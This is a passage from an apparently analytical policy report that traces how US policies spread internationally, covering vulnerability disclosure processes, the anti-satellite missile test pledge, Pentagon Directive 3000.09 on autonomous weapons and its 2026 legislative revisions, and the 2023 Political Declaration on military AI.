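The conduct test is the hardest to apply to a secret process. A year before Britain published anything, Hannigan said that it released more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found, so a similar figure afterwards would show no change. The percentage also counts trivial and devastating flaws equally, though an agency needs to keep only a few of the most useful.

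Britain did add outside scrutiny. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, first agreed to inspect the process at the GCHQ director's request and has had a statutory duty to do so since 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* records that the commissioner's staff observed a meeting of the Equity Board that year. This is a change in conduct, but American influence is an unlikely cause, since the American charter created no comparable inspector. In Canada, the intelligence review body began examining the signals intelligence agency's process in September 2023, according to a letter in NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment's Equities Management Framework* (2025).

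Even the publisher's own conduct is hard to check. Joyce promised annual reports with figures, but Lawfare later noted that there was little data on how the process worked. The US government eventually reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. Outsiders would need that second figure to judge whether disclosure is the default.

Britain, Australia and Canada would probably have had a process anyway, but it is less clear whether they would have published one. All of them faced the same pressure after Snowden's leaks and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread using a flaw that the NSA had kept secret. Two months before Britain published its process, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, called on governments to publish theirs, as it recalled in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. An older common source was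 a 2015 report, endorsed by the General Assembly, in which a UN expert group agreed that states should encourage the responsible reporting of flaws.

The charter most likely made it easier for close allies to publish what they were already doing, and gave reformers elsewhere a text to cite. It did not create a broad international norm. Seven years later, interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), a guide to carrying out the UN recommendation, still listed a government decision process among the measures that states "could" add once they had taken the basic steps.

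### Satellites: a promise in one sentence

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth's surface or an aircraft to a satellite without entering orbit. Five months earlier Russia had used one to destroy one of its own satellites, Cosmos 1408. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. Unlike Joyce, Harris openly presented the American commitment as the start of an international norm.

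American diplomats then took the pledge to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution calls on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

States make a pledge separately from voting for the resolution. By the end of 2023, 37 states had pledged, including the United States, fewer than a quarter of the number that voted in favour. Canada was the first to follow the United States, in May 2022. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea did so within six months, and by late 2023 every member of the European Union had pledged.

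The pledge easily passes the tests of order and route, and its wording is unusually easy to trace. Since 2007, UN guidelines on space debris had asked states to avoid intentionally destroying spacecraft by any method if doing so would leave long-lived debris. The American pledge is narrower and covers only tests with direct-ascent missiles. That limit reappears in the later pledges and in the title of the resolution. A government that drew only on the old guidelines would have had no reason to include it.

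Most of the states that made the pledge are American allies, but Switzerland, Austria and Ireland are neutral, and the 155 votes for the resolution came from every region. Still, the refusals by Russia, China and India matter more than additional pledges would. Russia and China objected that the resolution would let states keep developing and holding anti-satellite weapons, and they prefer their own draft treaty against weapons in space. India said it wanted a legally binding agreement. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical states applies especially here, because one test by any of the three could litter an orbit that everyone uses with debris.

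No state destroyed a satellite with a missile between the American pledge in April 2022 and the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. China carried one out in 2007, the United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, India tested in 2019 and Russia in 2021, which makes four in about fifteen years. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none over the period would be more than one in three even without the pledge. Of the 37 states that made the pledge, 36 had never destroyed a satellite this way and so had no such practice to give up. The United States had not done so since 2008.

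Countries have continued to test related weapons. China announced in April 2023 that it had tested a ground-based interceptor against a missile in mid-flight, a technology that can also be used against satellites. In May 2024 American officials said that Russia had launched a satellite that was probably a weapon for attacking other satellites. Neither act would break the pledge, which does not cover weapons already in orbit or tests that destroy no satellite.

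There is better evidence that the pledge made a difference than that the charter did. Support for stopping such tests predated the pledge, and the Russian explosion would have strengthened it anyway. But no other government made this promise in the five months between the explosion and Harris's speech, and several made it in nearly the same words within six months of the speech. The United States probably determined the form of the commitment and led other governments to make it sooner.

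### A procedure or a promise

The pledge spread further and faster partly because it requires so little of most states. A country with no anti-satellite missile can adopt it quickly and gives up nothing. To adopt the equities process, a government has to set up a board, decide which ministries sit on it and require its intelligence agencies to submit their best tools for review. Herpig and Schwartz warn that a process copied from abroad may not fit another country's laws and institutions. A count of adopters will therefore nearly always make the pledge look more successful, and should carry less weight than which adopters had something to give up.

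The two also differ in how easily others can detect cheating. Several countries and many private companies track objects in orbit, and nobody can hide the debris from a shattered satellite. But outsiders cannot see a flaw that an intelligence agency has decided to keep. A simple promise resembles the "no gas" rule that Schelling described, where one violation is obvious to everyone. Under the charter, an American official could follow every step correctly and still keep a dangerous flaw.

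Still, a promise can be easy to observe because it is narrow, and a state can keep it while switching to a weapon it doesn't mention. A procedure can handle cases its drafters never imagined, because it governs how officials decide without fixing the result.

The wording test also has to be applied differently to promises and procedures. A government that adopts a promise will usually repeat the sentence, because changing the wording changes the promise. A government that adopts a procedure sensibly rewrites it to fit its own offices, so an investigator should look for an unusual step that survives the rewriting, such as giving a trade ministry a voice in decisions about spying. It is harder to trace whether a government follows a procedure than whether it keeps a promise, but a publisher can help by releasing figures or admitting an inspector. In the American case, outsiders would have learned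 more about whether the process worked from even a yearly count of the software flaws kept secret, with no description of them, than they did from the charter.

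## Publishing a military review procedure: the US autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon published Directive 3000.09, its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, five years before the White House published its charter on software flaws. Foreign governments have had fourteen years to copy the directive, so it provides the longest record of how publishing a military AI procedure affects other countries.

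### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, although a person can stop the attack if the weapon is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous, provided its crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target.

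Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what a "specific target group" is. The glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. A drone sent after a column that a scout plane has just spotted is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. Tan describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

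A weapon's intended use also matters, sometimes more than its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Tan notes that a drone that could be autonomous is in effect semi-autonomous when used that way. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, and commanders may not turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without approval. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed platforms.

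### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that the design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define the phrase. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon but need not control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon can operate autonomously. American policy therefore does not require a "human in the loop" to approve each attack, although many people believe it does.

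American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. Someone usually has time to approve each shot from a drone circling a town, but not from a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

Other parts of the text make the phrase more specific. Controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do, and must include a clear way to switch functions off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. But the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and gives no figure for what is acceptable.

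### How a weapon gets approved

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model. Because the drone is autonomous, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. At this stage they look mostly at designs and plans. They must verify, for example, that the drone's targeting logic takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target, that a realistic testing plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

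The drone needs approval again before soldiers can use it in operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering in this review, and the officials look for results. Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including ways an enemy might try to defeat it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The drone also needs a final legal review, adequate training for its operators, and a system for detecting when changes in the battlefield or the data could make it fail.

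Approval covers only the version of the drone that the officials examined. If the Army later changes the algorithm, sends the drone into cities or adds trucks to its targets, it must go through both reviews again, provided the new version differs "substantially" from the old one, a threshold the directive doesn't define.

Testing duties reach much further than the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons must also go through realistic trials, including a search for unexpected behaviour, and engineers must check after software changes that safety features still work. But four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

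- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select equipment as targets. All four kinds still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process for buying weapons, and officials are supposed to document why an exemption applies.

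Even when a weapon does need senior review, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive already had the two reviews, the phrase about human judgment and most of the criteria. The 2023 edition mainly updated and explained them.

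| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | The same three at both stages | A different under secretary for development and for fielding |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Contains no such exception |
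| AI | No separate rules | Five ethical principles and specific testing duties |
| Help in applying the policy | Written guidelines | Also a flowchart and a permanent working group |

The Pentagon had adopted the five principles in February 2020. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes being able to be switched off if the system behaves in unintended ways. Officials answer the flowchart's yes-or-no questions to find out whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer is still unclear, they can ask the working group, which includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists.

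The change to the waiver has a limited effect. In an emergency, the waiver can relieve the senior officials of their duty to check the legal review, but the armed services must still carry out the review under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover. The new edition also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in several places, but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who headed the Pentagon office that led the revision, said that one aim was to make the policy clearer to readers inside and outside the Pentagon. His statement is the best evidence that the department had foreign and public readers in mind, since the purposes listed in the document are all domestic. Making the policy clear to foreign readers is a more modest aim than getting other countries to copy it, but some of the new material would help with both. For example,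 a foreign official setting up a similar review could use the flowchart almost unchanged.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Pentagon has published the steps of the review but almost nothing about the results. In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says that in 2026 the department was still disclosing little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. According to Tan, a natural reading of the policy is that the US military has not authorised any offensive fully autonomous weapon for deployment. But the department has not said this directly.

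Its silence is consistent with several possibilities. The armed services may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, leaving the senior officials little to review. The officials may have approved several weapons in secret, or rejected some. The deputy secretary may have waived the review whenever it was inconvenient. A foreign ministry considering copying the procedure would want to know which happened, because designing weapons around the exemptions would mean the review is largely untested, and routine waivers for convenience would mean it isn't binding.

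Congress has gradually demanded more information through the yearly defence authorization act, which sets policy for the department. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop (2024) described when the bill was nearly final. The report must list the weapons that have been approved, are under review or have a waiver, and the first was due by the end of 2025. The 2026 act requires notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

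So outsiders should now be able to read records of decisions, but only if they are members of congressional committees. The waiver notices have to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, which suggests that Congress saw little danger in disclosing the basic facts. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department doesn't have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, so an emergency measure could last for years without further scrutiny.

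### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2012 edition soon after it appeared. They welcomed it as in effect the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, but considered it weak because it could expire after ten years and officials could waive the review or approve a lethal weapon that passed it. When they reviewed the 2023 edition, they again found the policy inadequate and called for a treaty. Their basic objection is that the procedure sets out how to approve weapons that they believe no government should use.

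The directive's best-known defenders are Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, and Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 edition. They see it as neither a ban nor a licence. It requires senior officials to review an unfamiliar weapon before the department spends heavily on it and again before troops depend on it. Commanders also have a military reason to want this review, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target is ineffective. In a 2015 primer on human control, Horowitz and Scharre warned against definitions so strict that they would rule out weapons, such as homing munitions, that armies have used for decades without much controversy.

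The directive permits what its critics fear, but it also requires more of new weapons than most governments have publicly promised to require. The public can't tell whether it restrains anyone because the decisions made under it aren't public. One confirmed refusal to approve a weapon would help the defenders' case more than any further explanation of the criteria, while a series of routine waivers would strongly support the critics.

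### Did other governments copy it?

The directive came before nearly every other public policy on autonomous weapons, so it easily passes the test of order. In the wording test, however, the closest match abroad is to a later American text.

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 commits the allies to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words used in the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which the 2023 directive reprints. The strategy and the principles also both call for well-defined uses, testing over a system's whole life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO almost certainly drew on the American principles. The phrase "appropriate levels" may in turn have come from the 2012 directive, but NATO's sentence omits the word "human", and its strategy has no equivalent of the directive's two senior reviews.

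The British case is weaker. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This shares the American idea that the right amount of human involvement varies, but the only distinctive word it shares is "appropriate". Britain had also had a policy of keeping weapons under human control since long before then. Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons described a "system of control" with many layers, from design and legal review to training and orders in the field. Like the directive, it spreads human decisions over a weapon's whole life. But a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which the United States is not a party, already obliges Australia and Britain to review the legality of new weapons, so they did not need an American model for at least that step.

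The directive's phrase also competes with "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting in 2013. In September 2025, 42 states backed the idea at the UN talks. Tan considers the two phrases equally ambiguous, but a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards. Governments that want freedom to use autonomous weapons therefore have good reason to prefer "judgment", and those that want to restrict them to prefer "control". Neither phrase has the simplicity that made "no gas" an obvious point of agreement, so it is unsurprising that states haven't settled on one.

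The evidence of a route to other governments is good for the directive's phrase but poor for its review procedure. American officials explained the phrase at the United Nations, took part in NATO's drafting and later had the Political Declaration as another way to spread it. No similar evidence connects the two-stage review to a foreign ministry, and no other government appears to have published a review with the same structure. The directive also does poorly on the reach test, because the governments with similar language are close American allies.

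There is also no public evidence that any of them handles weapons differently as a result, so whether their conduct changed remains unknown. Without the directive, NATO would probably still have adopted AI principles, since many governments and companies were writing them at the time, but the wording would have been different. Britain and Australia would still have had legal reviews and some policy on human involvement.

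Other countries mostly adopted the vaguest part of the American approach. An ally can adopt "appropriate levels" by adding a sentence to a strategy, but the review would require it to give three busy officials a veto over weapons that its armed forces want, and to have testers who can imitate an enemy's countermeasures. The directive's detail, which should have made it a useful template, may have mattered little because few governments were close enough to fielding such weapons to need one.

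### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The directive had drawn unusual attention that February during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons.

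A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the "compressed" timetable. DefenseScoop, which obtained the letter, reported that Gallego asked whether the department had analysed how the changes might endanger its own troops. Weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied forces, or on civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then restrict the use of the bases. Gallego added that an adversary could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had rushed into service. This argument for testing doesn't depend on concern for international norms. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the department's new autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

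The Pentagon has also reportedly revised its targeting doctrine, which it has not released. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language item from Russian state media, relays a Western report based on an internal document. According to this account, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision resulted from years of study. Sputnik is a poor source on American military policy, and the reported passage concerns a possible future, so it is weak evidence of a change in practice. If the account is accurate, though, the unreleased doctrine may reveal more about where American policy is heading than the public directive does.

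The 90-day deadline passed in early September. As of early December 2026, neither a public text of a revised directive nor a press report that the Pentagon has issued one can be found. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without publicising it. If it did change the directive, the 2024 act required it to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

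Meanwhile, the department is still planning how to use the weapons. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on a timetable for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A foreign official who wants to follow American practice can still read the 2023 edition but can't be sure that it is current. Yearly reviews will make this problem recur. They may keep the policy up to date with the technology, but a text that changes every year is a less convenient model for other governments.

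### Writing the review into law

Congress has produced the closest imitation of the directive so far. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorization act, reported to the full Senate as U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write into law both the existing review process and the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also specify that the phrase requires operators to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

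The draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also bars such systems from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). A central record would hold data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the committee also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft gives a major role in testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, so the duties could become law without enough people to carry them out.

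The committee based much of this on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill copies parts of the directive's procedure. It has one review before development and another before fielding, and it calls for testing plans "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which is the directive's exact wording.

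The bill also changes the directive's procedure. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, consulting the vice chairman only on the second. The under secretary for policy, who takes part in both reviews under the directive, would have no vote. Approvals would last three years, whereas the directive sets no expiry date. The bill tries to define appropriate levels of human judgment, but its two "levels" describe how much danger a weapon poses if it fails, without specifying what a person must do in either case. It also adds an exemption for a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary finds it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days.

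Other lawmakers wanted different rules. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) contributed substantial parts of the committee's draft, including the principle in its title. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that principle as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In the House, a bipartisan group proposed a bill that would go further than the directive. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026), it would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI.

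The House version of the authorization act is less prescriptive than the Senate committee's. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and that it required procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. They also note that the Senate committee's draft doesn't address the directive's waiver, leaving it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews.

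The two chambers had not settled these differences by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's bill. No final text of the act can be found as of early December, so the autonomous weapons provisions remain proposals.

If Congress enacts the Senate committee's version, the Pentagon will no longer be able to drop the review by rewriting its own directive, and the basic procedure will stay public because statutes are public. Foreign governments would then have a more stable text to study, although they would still not learn from it which weapons had passed.

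## Carrying a national policy into an international text: the 2023 Political Declaration

The Pentagon published Directive 3000.09 in 2012 but for years made little effort to persuade other governments to adopt similar policies. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, calls this a missed opportunity. From 2020 American officials did share their methods through the AI Partnership for Defense, but only 16 countries took part. In the much more ambitious Political Declaration, the United States turned its defence policy into a list of things that "States should" do and invited any government to endorse it.

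### From Pentagon policy to an invitation

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. It had twelve points, most of which restated existing American policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, traces them to the Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 and NATO's very similar principles of 2021. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the final text clause by clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration, so their commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant but not of whether the text works.

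The Declaration covers far more than the directive, which applies only to weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" also include software for intelligence, logistics, payroll and promotions. But the Declaration sets out much less procedure. It asks only that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" systems whose failure would have serious consequences, whereas the directive requires named officials to approve a weapon twice. Steene and Jenks give the directive's two reviews as an example of such oversight, but an endorsing government can choose another arrangement.

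A government with no autonomous weapons could therefore endorse the Declaration without first setting up a review board. Even so, no other country publicly endorsed the February version. The American Journal of International Law reported no known endorsers as of the end of October. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), the United States revised the text because of this lack of support.

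### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the declaration's twelve original points. The final version has ten measures, lettered A to J, followed by commitments on how endorsers will carry them out.

| Measure in the November text | American counterpart | Change since February |
|---|---|---|
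| A. Adopt and implement principles | The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles | No duty to "publish" them |
| B. Legal reviews and similar steps | Pentagon law of war programme | "Effective" steps became "appropriate"; new clause on protecting civilians |
| C. Oversight by senior officials | Directive 3000.09 | No longer says "all" high-consequence systems |
| D. Less unintended bias | "Equitable" principle | "Deliberate" steps became "proactive" |
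| E. Appropriate care by personnel | "Responsible" principle | No mention of "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F. Auditable design and data | "Traceable" principle | Must also be transparent to defence staff |
| G. Training | Directive 3000.09 | New warning about trusting machines too readily |
| H. Well-defined uses | "Reliable" principle | None |
| I. Testing throughout a system's life | "Reliable" principle | Very little |
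| J. Safeguards against failure | "Governable" principle | The ability to switch a system off became an example, not a requirement |
| *Dropped:* human control of nuclear decisions | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Whole clause removed |

The revision moved the twelfth original point, on continued discussions, to the list of commitments and removed its reference to arms exports. The final text still contains this promise, although Depp (2024) wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the revision had abandoned it.

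Some of the changes made the text stronger. Depp welcomed the addition of transparency in measure F as a firmer commitment to accountability. Steene and Jenks interpret it more narrowly, saying it isn't meant to let anyone outside a country's own defence establishment inspect its systems. On that reading, the measure doesn't directly benefit a parliament or a rival state.

The change from "deliberate" to "proactive" suggests how the negotiations went. Depp thinks the new word means dealing with bias before it appears. The change also replaced the Pentagon's word with NATO's. Most of the early endorsers were NATO members, so they may simply have preferred a phrase they had already accepted.

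More surprisingly, the United States dropped "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Declaration. This is the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, and American diplomats had been defending it at the United Nations for years. None of the commentaries explains the omission. Governments that prefer the term human "control" to "judgment" may have objected, or negotiators may have thought "appropriate care" covered it. A country can therefore endorse the Declaration without accepting the best-known part of the directive it came from.

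### The missing nuclear clause

The February version said states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Depp reports that many potential endorsers disliked this provision because agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons seemed to legitimise the weapons. So some of the objections came from governments that wanted more disarmament.

The removed clause was the text's clearest promise and its best candidate for a focal point, because handing a launch decision to a machine would plainly have broken it.

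The practical loss was smaller, because the three nuclear powers that endorsed the Declaration in 2023, the United States, Britain and France, had already made the same promise in a joint statement. Keeping the clause would have added no nuclear-armed state to those already committed, unless one of the other six had then endorsed the text. Separately, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Negotiators may do better to take a rule like this directly to the few governments that can break it than to put it in a text meant for all governments.

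### Who endorsed it

The revised text gained support quickly. Steene and Jenks give 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group in London. Other accounts give 31, probably because they leave out the United States. The State Department's release on 13 November listed the United States and 45 others. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news article by Vergun, gave a total of 47 the following week. The total was 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Palayer and Bruun counted 58 at the end of 2024, the latest figure available.

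Growth therefore slowed sharply after the first group joined. The total is also slightly below a third of the UN's membership, and Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm rarely starts to spread by itself before reaching that share.

The 45 countries on the November list include 28 NATO members and three other US treaty allies: Australia, Japan and South Korea. The remaining 14 include Austria and Ireland, which are neutral, and Singapore, Morocco, Libya, Liberia and Malawi. Kahn notes that by January 2024 the endorsers came from all five UN regional groups.

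China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list. At least one report says that China endorsed the Declaration, but the South China Morning Post described China in November 2023 as "notably absent". The mistake probably arose because two texts came out of the same summit on the same day. China backed the REAIM "call to action", which the Dutch hosts promoted, but not the American Declaration.

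### Meetings, working groups and a toolkit

The endorsers promised to keep discussing how to carry out the measures, and the United States hosted their first full meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 endorsing governments, including the United States, and 14 observers attended. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told the outlet that the aim was to make sure the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

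The governments set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on "assurance", which covers defined uses, testing and safeguards such as an off switch. Canada and Portugal led the group on "accountability", which includes training and documentation. Austria led the group on "oversight", which includes legal reviews and supervision by senior officials. Mortelmans said the United States had chosen the technical topics because it had most to offer there.

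These meetings supplied some of the detail missing from the text. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, chief designer of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of guidance for officials, took delegates through the toolkit and answered questions. A week later he said that allies had responded very well. He was describing the reception of his own presentation, but the session at least gave foreign ministries a direct way to learn a procedure they could then copy.

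Endorsers also held an event at the UN in October 2024 to present their work to other governments. UN Web TV published the recording as *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Palayer and Bruun describe the working groups' tasks as holding technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. They don't name any national policy that an endorser adopted as a result.

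### What happened under the Trump administration

The endorsers planned a second full meeting for 2025, but there is no public record of one. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn referred in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* to training and assistance "previously done" under the Declaration, which suggests that this work had stopped. Horowitz had overseen the revision of Directive 3000.09 in the Biden administration and had no obvious reason to understate how much of that administration's diplomacy remained.

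The United States doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement of the Declaration, but its other decisions suggest that it no longer wants to lead such efforts. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that "too many" international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulation. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 also replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls "outdated".

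The United States changed its votes at the UN too. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list the opponents as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. A year earlier only Russia and North Korea had opposed a similar resolution. The United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting the previous one.

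The United States opposed the resolution on military AI, which did little more than call three days of informal talks in Geneva. At least 37 of the 45 countries that had joined the US-led Declaration by mid-November 2023 sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution.

### How the Declaration does on the six tests

The Declaration passes the test of order because every endorsement came after the American draft. But 27 of the 28 NATO members that endorsed it had already adopted NATO's principles in 2021. The exception was Finland, which joined the alliance in 2023. For those 27, the Declaration mostly repeated an existing commitment that itself had American origins.

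American language in documents that the United States didn't write is better evidence of influence than shared wording among the Declaration's endorsers, who all endorsed the same text. The outcome document of the 2026 REAIM summit, *Pathways to Action*, opens by saying that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". The Declaration begins similarly, saying that military AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". Both also call for defined uses, testing, audit trails or auditable documentation, and less unintended bias. The similarities suggest influence, although NATO's principles could be a common source for many of them.

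The policy's spread is easy to trace to American diplomats, who recruited endorsers, negotiated the text, hosted the meeting and demonstrated the toolkit. The Declaration reached further than Directive 3000.09, whose language appeared mainly among close allies, but no major military power outside the American alliance system endorsed it. Depp similarly argues that collecting signatures from governments that already agree only records an existing norm.

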